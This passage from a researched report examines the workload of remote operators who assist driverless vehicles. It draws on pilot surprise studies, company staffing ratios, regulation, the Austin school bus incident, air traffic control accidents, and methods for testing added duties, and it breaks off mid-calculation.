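An hour of depot driving would therefore maintain the skill that fades least. Operators would have more need to practise diagnosing problems without the vehicle's suggestions. The study does not show how much skill the pilots had lost, because it had no earlier scores to compare with and no group that had flown without automation.

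Casner and colleagues also asked the pilots about every two minutes what they were thinking about. Pilots whose thoughts wandered from the flight more often made more navigation errors. The researchers suggest that pilots can keep their thinking skills by actively following what the automation does. A correlation among 16 people can't establish this, since some people may be more prone to both wandering thoughts and errors. But if they are right, additional tasks could do harm long after they are finished. An operator who does paperwork while the buses drive themselves is not following what the automation does, and may be less able to diagnose a fault months later, even on a day without paperwork.

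### When an emergency doesn't follow the script

Pilots rehearse emergencies much more than most remote operators are likely to. Casner, Geven and Williams (2013) tested how well this prepares them. Eighteen airline pilots faced three kinds of event in a Boeing 747 simulator: a stall, in which the wings lose lift, a dangerous change of wind near the ground, and an engine failure on takeoff. Each pilot faced the events both as practiced in training and in less predictable forms. In training, for example, pilots usually cause a stall themselves by reducing power. In the less familiar version, a sudden change of wind caused it soon after takeoff or high in the descent.

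All 18 pilots responded correctly to the familiar versions, according to the press release *How prepared is your pilot to deal with an emergency?* (2015). In the less familiar versions, they often struggled or made critical errors, and their responses varied much more. Every pilot flew both versions in the same session of about two hours, so lack of skill at the basic manoeuvre can't explain the difference. Geven concluded that pilots also need to practise recognising an emergency in its different forms.

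The experiment made the unfamiliar events harder in other ways. For example, the researchers switched off the automatic alert for the dangerous wind, so pilots lost a useful warning as well as the chance to prepare. Kinney (2018), in *Physiological Arousal, Information Processing, Performance and Expertise in Expected and Unexpected Abnormal Flight Events*, adds that the co-pilot, who was working with the researchers, acted only when asked. In a real emergency, the two pilots would help each other.

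Other experiments support the same conclusion. Kinney describes one in which 73% of pilots used the correct procedure the first time they practised recovering from stalls, and all of them trained until they could do it. When a stall later surprised them, only 22% followed the correct procedure. Kinney's own simulator study also found that people performed worse in unexpected emergencies, and it found no significant difference among briefly trained university students, pilots with some experience and commercial pilots.

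Landman, Groen and colleagues (2017), in *The Influence of Surprise on Upset Recovery Performance in Airline Pilots*, tested twenty airline pilots on the same stall twice, once when they expected it and once as a surprise. The pilots first reviewed the recovery procedure and practised on eight other upsets. For the expected stall, they knew it would come when they reached a landmark. For the surprise stall, they believed a new part of the experiment had begun, about illusions of movement. Just as that stall started, the experimenter asked them to rate how sick they felt on a scale next to the throttle. Half the pilots had the surprise stall first.

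| Part of the recovery procedure | Stall expected | Stall by surprise |
|---|---|---|
| Switched off automatic thrust before steering | 11 of 20 pilots | 6 of 20 |
| Began by pushing the nose down | 16 of 20 | 6 of 20 |
| Responded promptly to stall warnings and avoided new ones | 10 of 20 | 5 of 20 |
| Used the trim control to help | 9 of 20 | 3 of 20 |

Pilots met an average of 2.3 of these four criteria when they expected the stall and 1.0 when it surprised them. No pilot did better in the surprise test. They also took longer to respond when surprised, 4.1 seconds compared with 2.0. All of them recovered without coming close to safety limits, so what they had practised still helped, although they followed the procedure less well.

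Kinney objects that the distracting question may have caused the errors as much as the surprise did. This makes the experiment a poor measure of surprise alone, but more relevant to operators who have an additional task. An operator who is looking up a connection for a passenger when a bus reports a strange fault is in a similar position to a pilot looking at a sickness scale. A test that announces the fault in advance would probably overestimate how well that operator copes.

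### Practice that carries over

Psychologists distinguish between routine and adaptive expertise, terms that Giyoo Hatano and Kayoko Inagaki introduced in the 1980s. Routine experts are fast and accurate in familiar situations. Adaptive experts also understand why their methods work, so they can change them when the situation changes. In remote assistance, a routine expert knows that an obstacle alert with reflections usually calls for clearance, while an adaptive expert also knows that the shuttle can't tell a reflection from a wall, and so may wonder whether it has failed to recognise a hose too.

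Time on the job does not by itself produce adaptive expertise. Kinney describes a study of US Air Force accident reports in which pilots with more flying hours handled fully practised emergencies better, but had no such advantage when the emergency included something new. The train drivers in the earlier experiment also had no clear advantage in recognising why an automated train needed help.

Varied training seems to help more. Several of the researchers behind the stall experiment had another 20 airline pilots practise with engine and rudder failures in a simulated light propeller aircraft. Each pilot flew 14 short runs in about half an hour. Ten practised one kind of failure at a time and knew what would happen. For the other ten, the kinds of failure alternated, and the timing, the wind and the side on which the engine failed also changed. These pilots did not know at the start of each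 pair of runs which failure was coming.

In the final test, at an unfamiliar airport, one engine slowly lost power and the rudder then became almost useless. Nine of the ten pilots with varied practice landed on the runway, compared with two of the ten with predictable practice. Four of the other eight lost control in the air. None of the pilots had practised landing with this combination of faults, so those who succeeded had applied what they knew to a new problem.

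During practice, the varied group had taken longer to identify some of the failures. An employer who compared only practice scores could have chosen the worse training. Another experiment found a similar reversal among 20 beginners who practised landing approaches in a simulator. Those whose view of the runway kept changing did worse in training than those who always saw the same view, but better in a final test under new conditions.

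The benefit of varied practice had limits. The airline pilots also flew a test in which the speed indicator gradually began to show too low a speed, a fault unrelated to their practice. Pilots with varied practice took 118 seconds on average to identify it and the others took 136, a difference that could be due to chance. The main test took place in the same session as the practice, so it can't show how long the benefit lasts. A remote operator who had trained with reflections in puddles, shop windows and wet leaves might handle a mirror on a passing lorry better, but not necessarily a firefighter's signals.

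Routine practice is still necessary. An operator who has to search for the right button has less attention left for the firefighter, and people can hardly adapt a procedure they have never mastered. Shiffrin and Schneider found that when people had learned a group of letters as a category, even their slow, deliberate searches improved. Some education researchers argue that beginners learn little from open-ended problems without guidance, because they lack the knowledge to make sense of them. It therefore seems sensible for operators to learn the common requests first, then variations of them, before employers expect them to deal with a fire.

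People may also be able to practise coping with surprise itself. In a study by Gillen of 40 two-pilot crews, reported by the Flight Safety Foundation, some crews received brief training in managing the short period of impaired thinking that can follow a fright. The trained crews did equally well in two emergencies, one at high altitude and one at low altitude, which Gillen took as a sign that the training had broad benefits. In the high-altitude emergency, success depended most on identifying the problem correctly, so staying calm probably helps most when it leads people to reassess what is wrong.

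### What a good score on familiar requests proves

Schrank and colleagues justify having a remote operator partly by people's ability to deal creatively with unforeseen situations. But good performance on the rehearsed requests in their experiment shows only that people can learn the workplace and handle those requests promptly, even while remembering digits. An employer could reasonably use such results to estimate the workload from requests that recur in the same form.

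Tests of routine tasks are of limited use for predicting how many mistakes operators will make in service. Suppose an operator correctly handles 99% of familiar requests and 60% of new ones, and one request in 20 is new. In 1,000 requests, the operator will make about 10 mistakes with the 950 familiar ones and 20 with the 50 new ones. A test that used only familiar requests would predict about 10 mistakes instead of 30, and repeating it would not correct the error.

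An additional task can make the prediction even less accurate. If answering a passenger's call has no effect on familiar requests but lowers success with new ones from 60% to 40%, total mistakes rise from about 30 to 40. The success rate on familiar requests would still be 99%, so the employer would conclude that the calls were harmless. The operator had attention to spare during the test because they already knew the answers.

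## What do companies and regulators now require of remote operators?

When a company chooses how many vehicles each operator will serve, it also decides how much spare attention its operators need. Waymo wrote in *Advice, not control* (February 2026) that it has roughly 70 remote assistants on duty worldwide at any given time. With a fleet of 3,000 cars, that is one assistant for about 43 cars.

These assistants wait in a pool, and software passes each request to someone who is free and certified for that kind of request. Unlike the people in the Coventry experiment, they don't watch cars. The figure of 43 cars per assistant also includes cars that are parked, charging or in the workshop. If two thirds of the fleet were on the road, each assistant would serve about 29.

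Other companies have given lower figures. Cruise gave a figure of 15 to 20 cars per assistant in 2023, the year before its owner, General Motors, gave up the robotaxi business. In 2025 the Chinese company Pony.ai gave a figure of up to 20 cars per assistant and aimed for 30 by the end of that year. It had about 2,000 robotaxis by the time of its *Second Quarter 2026 Earnings Conference Call* (2026), where it said only that the ratio had "improved significantly", which to investors means more cars per person.

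When one of Baidu's Apollo Go cars needs assistance, a remote driver in Wuhan takes over, according to the Center for Internet and Society at Stanford Law School. This makes Baidu, China's largest robotaxi company, hard to compare with any of these, because someone who is driving one car can't answer questions from 20 others.

### What a ratio leaves out

Kyle Vogt, then Cruise's chief executive, said in 2023 that people were assisting its cars 2% to 4% of the time, which allows a rough estimate of how busy its assistants were. An assistant responsible for 15 cars would be busy 30% of the time at the 2% rate, while one responsible for 20 cars would be busy 80% of the time at the 4% rate, so similar ratios of cars to assistants can mean very different workloads.

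Nobody outside Waymo can do this calculation for its assistants. Its cars provide more than 400,000 rides a week, or about 34 an hour for each assistant on duty. If every ride produced one 30-second request, the assistants would be busy 28% of the time. If every ride produced two one-minute requests, each assistant would have 68 minutes of work per hour. The real figures could be well below either example, and they vary with the time of day.

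In February 2026, Edward Markey, a US senator from Massachusetts, asked Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox how often their vehicles need help from remote operators. All seven companies refused to say, according to his office's report, *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026).

Some companies gave reasons for withholding their figures. May Mobility, which runs driverless shuttles, said that companies don't measure requests in a standard way, so the numbers could mislead. That is a fair objection to ranking the companies against each other, but a weaker reason for withholding the figures from a regulator who wants to know whether one company has enough staff.

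Waymo's letter to Markey (2026) argues that the raw number of requests is not very informative, because the car resolves the vast majority of them before an assistant answers. If so, it would be more useful to count the requests that take up an assistant's time, including those the car resolves while the assistant is still studying the scene. Waymo tracks requests by city and time of day to plan its staffing, but it treats its request rates and its ratio of operators to vehicles as trade secrets.

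Waymo said that a car requesting remote help gets an answer within "a matter of seconds" on average. This suggests that waits are short and questions are simple on an ordinary day. The average wait can be much longer when many cars send requests at once, as happened during the San Francisco power cut.

Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, described the most direct protection against such a surge. The company monitors in real time how busy its assistants are and, if necessary, takes robotaxis out of service, calls in more staff or transfers work to another centre. Zoox didn't say how busy assistants must be before it takes these steps.

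The ratio of cars to remote assistants can also rise while the remaining work gets harder. In 2022, about 90% of remote interactions at Motional, another robotaxi developer, concerned unusual stationary obstacles. That share has since fallen to about 6% because the cars learned to get around more of these obstacles themselves. If all other kinds of request stayed equally common, there would now be about 11 requests for every 100 in 2022, and a manager might give each assistant nine times as many cars. But ten of those 11 would be of kinds that used to make up only a tenth of requests. Motional didn't publish totals or say how long each kind takes, so this calculation only illustrates why an old ratio can't simply be scaled up.

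### Can the car ignore bad advice?

The companies' main defence is that their vehicles do the driving and would stay safe if no remote operator answered a request for help. An Aurora truck that gets no reply is supposed to make a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the motorway. May Mobility's driving software has to approve any suggestion from an operator, and can reject, adjust or delay it. In Pony.ai's *First Quarter 2026 Earnings Conference Call* (2026), its technology chief, Tiancheng Lou, said that remote assistants give only high-level guidance and that the car is responsible for avoiding collisions, so that a wrong input or a network delay can't cause an accident.

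If this is right, a tired or busy assistant can delay a journey but can hardly cause a crash. Waymo also points to its safety record. Over its first 127 million driverless miles, its cars had 90% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers in the same areas. That record covers the whole service, including remote assistants' mistakes, so it is good evidence that the present arrangement works. It doesn't show how much more work the assistants could take on.

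Two companies let operators move the vehicle remotely in limited cases. As a last resort, Tesla's operators can take direct control of a car travelling at no more than 2 miles per hour, and can then drive it at up to 10. Waymo has a tool for moving a stopped car off a fast road at 2 miles per hour, but had never used it outside training when it wrote to Markey. Neither company explained in its letter who would handle the operator's other requests in the meantime.

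Markey's office worries about the delay in the connection between car and assistant. Average one-way delays ranged from about 100 to 300 milliseconds, and Waymo's were 150 for its US centres and 250 for those in the Philippines. The office cites research suggesting that 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, but acknowledges that no research has found a dangerous level for remote assistance. An assistant who takes several seconds to study a scene adds far more delay than the network does. If the car does check the advice against its current surroundings, an extra tenth of a second shouldn't matter much.

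The office's other doubt, about whether cars do ignore bad advice, has better support.

### The school bus in Austin

On 12 January 2026, at about 7:55 a.m., a vehicle with an automated driving system passed a school bus that had stopped to pick up pupils in Austin, Texas. The bus was flashing its red lights and had extended its two stop arms, which means that drivers in both directions must wait. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the first account from investigation HWY26FH007, describes the incident.

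An empty Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus facing the other way with its stop arms out. Three human drivers then passed the bus. The car sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?", and a fourth driver passed while it waited for a reply. An assistant in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The car drove past the bus with the stop arms still out, and the driver behind followed it, but nobody was hurt.

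The car's ability to reject advice didn't help here, possibly because of the kind of question involved. Software can check a suggested path against its own view of the road. In an example from Waymo, a car delayed taking a suggested route because a cyclist was about to cross it. But when the software is uncertain whether a bus's signals are active, it has little basis for overruling a person's answer. The claim that cars can refuse unsafe advice is therefore more convincing for advice about obstacles than for advice about what something means.

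The NTSB's preliminary account, dated 3 March 2026, does not connect the assistant's wrong answer with workload. The investigators didn't say how many requests the assistant had handled that morning, how long the answer took, or whether the assistant had other duties. Someone with plenty of time could also have overlooked the lights or misread the picture. The NTSB had not yet determined a probable cause at that point.

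Markey's office asked whether the assistant had a US driving licence and whether a slow connection had given the assistant an outdated picture. The office's criticism of overseas staff doesn't apply here, since the assistant was in Michigan. A slow connection is possible, but the NTSB didn't report one.

Austin's school district had already reported several cases of Waymo cars passing stopped school buses since the start of the school year, and in December 2025 Waymo had recalled 3,067 cars to update their software. The NTSB describes remote assistance only in the January 12 case, so the others may have had different causes.

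Markey had also asked each company to describe any crash or near miss that remote assistance contributed to. Motional reported none. Waymo, writing five weeks after the Austin incident, withheld its answer as confidential. Without such records, outsiders can't tell whether assistants give more wrong answers when they are busy.

### What else do the assistants do?

Several companies already combine advising vehicles with other duties. Waymo's assistants suggest paths around obstacles and check whether a car is occupied or clean. Its most experienced staff, the Event Response Team, deal with collisions, talk to police and passengers, collect data for official reports and arrange towing. They count towards the 70 people on duty, so fewer than 70 may be free for ordinary requests after a serious incident.

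In Santa Monica, California, a Waymo car braked from 17 miles per hour but hit a pupil, who had minor injuries. According to the NTSB, a remote assistant in Michigan called the emergency services and later directed the car to the kerb. Both duties concerned the same event, so a person who knew what had happened was well placed to do them. It would be harder to make a call about one car while another waited for advice.

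Waymo limits this conflict by giving complex incidents to a separate team. Schrank and colleagues recommended a similar separation of roles for shuttle operators. Tesla's operators may respond to requests from both the car and its passengers, whom they can speak to over an audio link. Tesla didn't say whether one operator does both at once.

The companies are stricter about private distractions. They also differ widely in how long people work, as their letters show.

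| Company | Shift | Breaks | Measures against distraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | 12 hours | Lunch and other breaks, away from the workstation | Limits on personal devices and irrelevant conversation |
| May Mobility | 8¼ hours, including breaks | 10 minutes for every 75 worked, plus 30 for lunch | Phones out of reach, no general web browsing |
| Tesla | About 7½ hours of active work | Two of 15 minutes, plus 30 for lunch | Software that detects inattention |
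| Waymo | Typically 9 hours | Assistants can log out when tired | No personal devices on the operations floor |

May Mobility's frequent breaks fit the research on long periods of monitoring better than a 12-hour shift does. Aurora's assistants may have an easier job because they answer requests and don't have to spot faults, but Aurora disclosed no error rates for the last hours of a shift.

All seven companies train their assistants. Motional's training takes about 60 days and includes practice on a closed course and supervised work on the job. Waymo certifies people separately for each kind of request, uses recordings of real events in simulations and retrains everyone every six months. It judges them on correctness as well as handling time. In their letters, none of the companies describes testing how a second duty affects an assistant's answers.

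An outside audit gives limited reassurance. TÜV SÜD, a certification company, spent several days at a Waymo assistance centre in 2025 and confirmed that Waymo follows the industry's own best-practice guide. The audit covered training, daily operations and whether staff were assisting the cars rather than driving them remotely. Waymo's description of the audit doesn't mention a workload limit.

### How many vehicles does the law allow?

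China sets the clearest staffing ratio. The Chinese Ministry of Transport's *(Trial) Guidelines on Transportation Safety Services for Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) require a company that runs fully driverless taxis to have the city's approval and at least one remote safety officer for every three cars. Driverless buses must have a driver or safety officer on board. Safety officers must know the traffic laws and the routes, be able to take control in an emergency, and receive new training whenever the driving software changes. The guidelines set no response time and don't forbid safety officers from having other duties.

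Pony.ai's ratio of 20 cars per assistant seems to conflict with this limit of three. The jobs may differ, since the ministry's safety officers must be able to take control and Pony.ai's assistants can't. Cities may also apply the guidelines in different ways, and the ministry issued them only as a trial version. The limit is cautious for someone who answers occasional questions, but less so for someone who may have to drive one car while two others keep driving unwatched.

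In March 2026, around 100 Apollo Go cars suddenly stopped in the streets of Wuhan, stranding some passengers in fast traffic. A required ratio of officers to cars would not have prevented this. Even with one officer for every three cars, two thirds of the passengers would have had to wait while officers dealt with other cars. Semafor's *China slows robotaxi rollout after system failure* (2026) reported that China suspended new robotaxi licences after the incident.

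German law, by contrast, sets no fixed number of vehicles for a technical supervisor, the person who oversees driverless vehicles remotely. The rules on safe stops and non-urgent requests described earlier limit how urgently a vehicle may need that person. This addresses the main danger of vehicles queuing for help, provided each vehicle recognises that it needs help. The law also requires supervisors to have a technical qualification. They must contact passengers after an emergency stop, which adds work at a busy moment.

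A separate German ordinance covers remote driving. It took effect on 1 December 2025 for a five-year trial period, and it treats the person at the remote controls as the vehicle's driver. A driver's responsibilities leave little room for dispatching or watching other vehicles.

The United Kingdom has left most of the details for later. Its Automated Vehicles Act 2024 creates a licence for companies that run journeys with nobody in the vehicle responsible for driving, and makes those companies responsible for overseeing the journeys. The Act doesn't limit how many vehicles one person may oversee. Ministers can set more specific requirements through regulations, and the government planned to bring the full system into force in the second half of 2027.

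In March 2026, Senator Markey's office found no federal standards for remote assistance in the United States. Markey asked the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal vehicle safety regulator, to investigate, and said he was working on a bill to impose "strict guardrails". Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reported that his main concerns were safety, national security and privacy, especially where assistants work overseas. In his letter to the companies, he noted that only Florida required remote operators to be in the United States. A licence and an American workplace may help an assistant understand road signs, but neither limits how many cars or calls the assistant handles at once.

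California regulates training and some response times. Zoox says it trains its assistants according to the state's rules for driverless vehicles. Since July 2026, a state law has also required companies to provide an emergency telephone line and to direct their cars away from an area within two minutes when emergency officials tell them to. Fortune (2026) reported that at a hearing in March, before these requirements began, San Francisco's emergency management director complained that police and firefighters were becoming "a default roadside assistance" for robotaxis. Moving a fleet within two minutes is mainly a job for software, but people have to answer the telephone line, and they shouldn't be the same people who are handling the cars' requests for help.

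In the US, the Federal Aviation Administration's ordinary rules for small drones set a much stricter limit. One person may fly only one drone at a time unless the agency grants a waiver. In August 2025, the agency proposed rules for drones flying beyond the operator's sight that would let one person oversee several largely automated aircraft. As with road vehicles, the person would no longer steer, so the regulator has to judge the automation and the person's workload together.

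### One controller, two jobs

For decades, air traffic control supervisors have merged two positions under one controller at quiet times and split them again when traffic grows. In 2015, controllers in Sundsvall, Sweden, began directing traffic at Örnsköldsvik airport through cameras. A controller at a remote tower centre like this one could in principle handle several small airports.

European guidance treats serving several airports at once as a separate way of working that needs its own safety assessment. The number of airports alone would be a poor limit, because two airports with one flight an hour each are easy to serve until both flights arrive together and one has an emergency. A controller can ask an aircraft on the ground to wait, but an aircraft that is about to land can't wait for long.

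On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian airliner and a cargo aircraft collided over Überlingen, in southern Germany, killing all 71 people aboard the two planes. A controller in Zurich was doing two jobs at the time. His colleague had gone to rest, a practice that managers had tolerated for years. Traffic was light, but he had to guide a delayed airliner into Friedrichshafen airport using a second workstation and another radio frequency.

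Technicians were also working on the equipment that night. The visual collision warning was unavailable and the main telephone system was switched off. The backup line had a fault, so the controller spent time trying in vain to call Friedrichshafen. Controllers in Karlsruhe saw the danger but couldn't reach him by phone. He noticed the danger only 43 seconds before the collision and told the Russian crew to descend. The Russian plane's on-board warning system instructed its crew to climb, while the cargo plane's system instructed its crew to descend. The Russian crew followed the controller's instruction.

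Germany's air accident investigators counted the late discovery among the immediate causes, along with the Russian crew's decision to descend against the warning system's instruction. They also criticised the managers for tolerating a single controller at night. One late flight and a broken telephone used up the controller's spare time, so the usual amount of traffic is a poor guide to whether merging workstations is safe. The case doesn't prove that one person could never have handled both.

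On 29 January 2025, an army helicopter and a regional airliner collided near Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport, killing 67 people. One controller was handling both helicopters and the airport's arriving and departing aircraft, jobs that the tower could have split between two people. A year later, the NTSB's findings mainly emphasized a helicopter route that ran too close to a runway's approach path and the system's heavy reliance on pilots to see and avoid each other. The NTSB also found that the high workload of the combined positions helped cause the tower team's loss of situation awareness and poorer performance.

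This is stronger evidence about combined duties than the Austin case, because the investigators examined the controller's workload and found that it mattered. The NTSB also criticised the lack of a process for assessing risk as conditions changed during a shift. Without one, a tower has to depend on controllers to notice when they are overloaded. At Zurich, a second controller was in the building, but the controller at the screens didn't call him back.

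## How can an additional duty be designed and tested before it is assigned?

The controller at Zurich had to judge for himself, late at night, whether two jobs had become too much for one person. An employer can make much of that judgment in advance by deciding who takes which calls and what an operator stops doing when a vehicle signals for help. The employer can then test the arrangement before passengers depend on it.

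### Who should answer the passengers?

Wolf and colleagues suggest that the fleet manager or a customer support team answer general enquiries and forward only those about driving. Remote operators could still talk to people in the vehicle they are helping. This exception makes sense because the operator already knows why the bus has stopped, while a colleague would have to ask. The researchers did not test this division of work on operators.

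In a small control centre, assigning vehicles and calls to separate operators can make vehicles wait longer. In the earlier example, one operator had 20 vehicles and 12 minutes an hour of three-minute calls, and vehicles waited 84 seconds on average if they went ahead of calls that hadn't started. If two such operators split the work so that one helps all 40 vehicles and the other takes all the calls, the average wait for vehicles rises to 120 seconds. With ten operators and 200 vehicles, six could help vehicles while four took calls, and vehicles would wait about 3 seconds. A small company may still prefer separate roles if calls make operators give wrong answers, but it may need another operator to keep the waits short.

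### Holding other work back

A company that combines the roles can use software to control when calls and vehicle requests reach an operator. When an operator accepts a vehicle's request, the phone system sends new calls to someone else until the operator has closed the request. The software also has to send vehicle requests to a colleague while an operator is on a call they can't drop.

A gate can't help if the operator has already begun a task when a request arrives. For paperwork, the screen can save each entry and mark the last completed step, so that the operator doesn't have to remember it. For ordinary calls, a single button could pass the caller to a colleague. The evidence for these measures is indirect. It comes mainly from the interruption experiments described earlier, in which even a few seconds of other work made people lose their place.

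If several vehicles need help, somebody also has to decide which to help first. Colley and colleagues tracked the gaze of people guiding vehicles through roadworks and found that they paid very little attention to the list of requests. One participant wanted the main view to switch automatically to the most urgent vehicle after a brief warning. The switch could interrupt an unfinished instruction to another vehicle, so it would be better to send the urgent request to a free colleague if there is one.

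Wolf and colleagues have the fleet manager prioritise requests. *FleetAgent* (2026) proposes software that uses short data messages from the vehicles to identify which vehicles are likely to need attention, and explains their situation to the operator. Ranking vehicles this way could help a team use its time well, but a vehicle that wrongly reports that it has no problem might be ranked last.

### Vehicles that can wait and staff who can step in

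All these arrangements depend on vehicles being able to wait. Wolf and colleagues assume that a vehicle always safely reaches a minimal risk condition, which is a stable, stationary state with a minimal risk of a crash. Even then, a vehicle that waited too long for instructions in the simulated roadworks would cause a traffic jam, because other traffic was not allowed to overtake.

An employer could set a maximum wait for each kind of stopping place and compare it with the longest task an operator can't interrupt. If a bus can wait for five minutes in a lay-by but only 30 seconds at a junction, an operator whose buses stop in lay-bys could take a three-minute call, but one whose buses stop at junctions could do so only if a colleague can handle requests from those buses.

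Planners can prevent some requests from coinciding. *Vehicle Routing Problems in the Age of Semi-Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a method for choosing routes and times so that the vehicles needing a remote controller never outnumber the controllers available. If three controllers are on duty and four buses would reach difficult roadworks at the same time, the planner delays or reroutes one bus. This works for needs known in advance, but not for unexpected ones such as a power cut.

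People doing other work are an obvious reserve for surges, provided they are trained and can drop that work at once, but they must start helping early. Suppose three operators serve 100 vehicles, two colleagues do paperwork, and requests triple to five a minute. Each request takes a minute, so the queue grows by two vehicles a minute. If the colleagues join after five minutes, ten vehicles are already waiting, and five operators can only stop the queue from growing. To shorten it, the company must add more people or take vehicles out of service.

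### What should the screen show?

An operator with another duty looks at the vehicles less often, so they need to learn more from each glance at the screen. People in the Coventry experiment intervened more often when a car's amber border was missing. Bogg and Birrell tested this on the last stop of one car in each trial. The 24 participants saw 48 of these stops designed to tempt them to intervene and 48 harmless ones.

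Bogg and Birrell suggest that an unexplained stop bothers people, and that doing something feels more responsible than waiting. But the altered stops always came last, so practice or tiredness may also have influenced people.

The researchers recommend that cars send a confirmation when all is well and none when they are uncertain. This may suit people who only watch. An operator who is reading a passenger's message could easily fail to notice that a confirmation is missing, so an uncertain car should alert the operator. An alert that directs the operator's eyes to the problem, as in the remote-train experiment, would be better still.

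Highlighting other road users can prevent mistakes even when the operator has plenty of time. In *The effects of camera perspective and augmentation on performance, situation awareness* (Schrank, Kaas and colleagues, 2026), 37 people helped a simulated shuttle turn left at a busy junction where the traffic-light signal had failed. They watched for a gap in traffic and pressed a button to start the turn. Each person made 24 turns in counterbalanced order, half of them in fog that limited visibility to 25 metres. In half the turns, boxes based on sensor data marked the relevant vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians.

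| Measure | Without boxes | With boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Collision rate in fog | 0.41 | 0.11 |
| Mental demand in fog (1 to 21) | 17.6 | 12.5 |
| Self-rated awareness in fog (SART, −14 to 46) | 10.6 | 23.9 |
| Decision time, with and without fog | 23.5 seconds | 28.3 seconds |

With the boxes, collisions in fog were about as rare as in clear weather. In *Improving road user perception in adverse weather*, Schrank, Wilbrink and colleagues (2025) had found a similar benefit with 34 people. But participants took almost five seconds longer to decide, so an employer who judged the displays only by speed would have rejected the safer one.

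The 2026 study concludes that quick decisions reduce safety, and advises against time limits and time-critical tasks for remote assistants. The advice is sensible, and a caller on hold can put an operator under similar pressure. But the study does not clearly show that haste itself caused collisions, because the boxes changed both how quickly people decided and what they could see. People decided faster with a view from directly above than with one from above and behind the shuttle, without having more collisions.

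Schrank's (2026) dissertation, *User-Centered Development and Evaluation of an Adaptive and Modular Human-Machine Interface*, brings together several studies of such a workstation. People rated its usability as satisfactory to good, and their workload was no more than medium even with a second task. Schrank suggests that further research could determine which display features suit each kind of request, so that a workstation could adapt to the situation or to the operator's state. The studies tested the displays but not this kind of adaptation.

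### Can sensors tell when an operator is overloaded?

A workstation that adapts to the operator has to estimate how busy they are. Sensors record signals such as heartbeat, sweating and pupil size, and a computer model compares them with recordings of people doing easy and hard tasks. If the model classifies the operator's current work as hard, the system could hold back calls or send the next vehicle to a colleague.

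*REVELIO* (Oppelt, Foltyn and colleagues, 2025) tested models that use sensor data to tell hard work from easy work. Its 83 participants did a memory task, drove in a simulator or played video games. Models were scored on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. With the best combination of sensors, a model scored 0.87 on people it had not seen before, as long as it had been trained on others doing the same tasks. A model trained without driving data scored only 0.41 on driving, which is worse than guessing, and was still far too confident in its answers.

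The most useful signal of workload depends on the task. Facial expressions were the best single guide in the driving simulator but almost useless in the games, while pupil size was good for the memory task but much weaker for driving. A model trained on a digit-memory task might therefore fail when an operator is looking at a flooded road or calming a passenger.

Speed is another problem. The models made a prediction every 20 seconds from the previous 40 seconds of data, and they were noticeably less accurate with only five seconds. Many remote assistance requests in experiments take 30 to 45 seconds, so the system might detect a difficult request only when the operator has nearly finished it.

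False alarms would be common too. Suppose an operator is overloaded 5% of the time, and a model correctly identifies both overloaded and normal periods 75% of the time, roughly the accuracy that Oppelt and colleagues report for familiar tasks. The alarm would then be on for 27.5% of the shift, and about six out of seven alarms would be false.

A model can also classify stress and effort more accurately for some people than for others. In *Synheart Capacity* (2026), a study of wearable sensors with 21 people, a model classified one person's stress and effort almost perfectly. For another person, its accuracy was 87% for effort and 69% for stress, compared with 50% for guessing. *Towards a Unified Modality-Agnostic Multimodal Framework for Cognitive Workload Assessment* (2026), which tested 11 people, warns that a wrong classification could trigger an unsuitable intervention or leave high demand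 unnoticed.

Awareness is harder to measure with sensors than workload is. In *Predicting Situation Awareness from Physiological Signals*, Smith, Endsley and Clark (2025) used six kinds of sensor, including brain and eye sensors, on 31 people doing cockpit-like tasks. About every two minutes, the task froze and participants answered 18 questions that tested their awareness. The main model predicted 36% of the variation in total awareness scores, but none of the variation in understanding. A method that combined separate predictions from each sensor raised these figures to 41% and 29%.

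Every participant's data helped train the models that predicted their scores, so the results don't show how well the method would work for a new operator. Smith and colleagues say the method may not yet be useful for intervening in real time.

For now, a control centre can run its gate on simpler information that its software already records: whether an operator has a request open, how many vehicles are waiting and whether the operator is on the phone. Body signals may still be useful in a trial, where a wrong reading doesn't send a vehicle to the wrong person.

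### A test in eight steps

An employer that wants to add a duty, such as answering timetable questions, could test it as follows.

1. Measure the present job first. Nick, Käppler and Deml, in *Interaction Methods for Teleoperation*, timed 18 people as each handled 18 requests one after another. Average times ranged from 28 seconds for classifying an obstacle to 36 for setting points on a route, and people became faster as they went on. Operators should therefore practise until their times level off.

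2. Add one duty. If calls, paperwork and five more buses all arrive together, nobody can tell which of them caused the extra mistakes.

3. Randomise the order, so that some operators begin with the duty and others without it. In the experiment with spoken digits, a partly fixed order may have hidden some of the harm.

4. Include unfamiliar, simultaneous and rare events. They should sometimes begin in the middle of a call, without a warning that a test is coming. Each operator can be surprised by a particular event only once, so the test needs several versions of it.

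5. Run full shifts, including the quiet hours that short experiments leave out.

6. Score missed events and wrong answers as well as time. Someone who doesn't know whether the operator had the extra duty should judge the answers. The score should also include needless interventions, since an operator who stops every bus will miss very little.

7. Fix the stopping rules beforehand. Suppose operators normally miss 5% of planted events, and the employer will stop the trial if they miss six or more of the first 40 with the new duty. A harmless duty would trigger the rule about 1% of the time. One that raised misses to 20% would trigger it about 84% of the time, but one that raised them to 10% would do so only about 21% of the time. The rule thus catches serious harm early, and the rest of the trial has to look for smaller effects. The employer also shouldn't end the trial early just because the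 results look good one afternoon.

8. If the results are acceptable, widen the duty gradually. Operators could start with short calls at quiet times, while a colleague stands ready to take over. Longer calls and busier hours can follow once the records support them.

### How many events are enough?

Operators may miss no events in a trial and still miss many in service. If they missed 1% of events, the chance of seeing no misses in 300 independent events would be 0.99^300, or about 5%. After 300 events without a miss, the 95% upper bound on the miss rate is therefore about 1%, or up to about 100 misses a year in a service with 10,000 such events. To lower the bound to 0.1%, the employer would need about 3,000 events without a miss.

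It takes even more events to compare two conditions. Suppose operators miss 5% of events in their present job, and the employer wants to know whether a new duty raises this to 10%. With the usual two-sided 5% significance test and an 80% chance of detecting the rise, the number of events needed in each condition is

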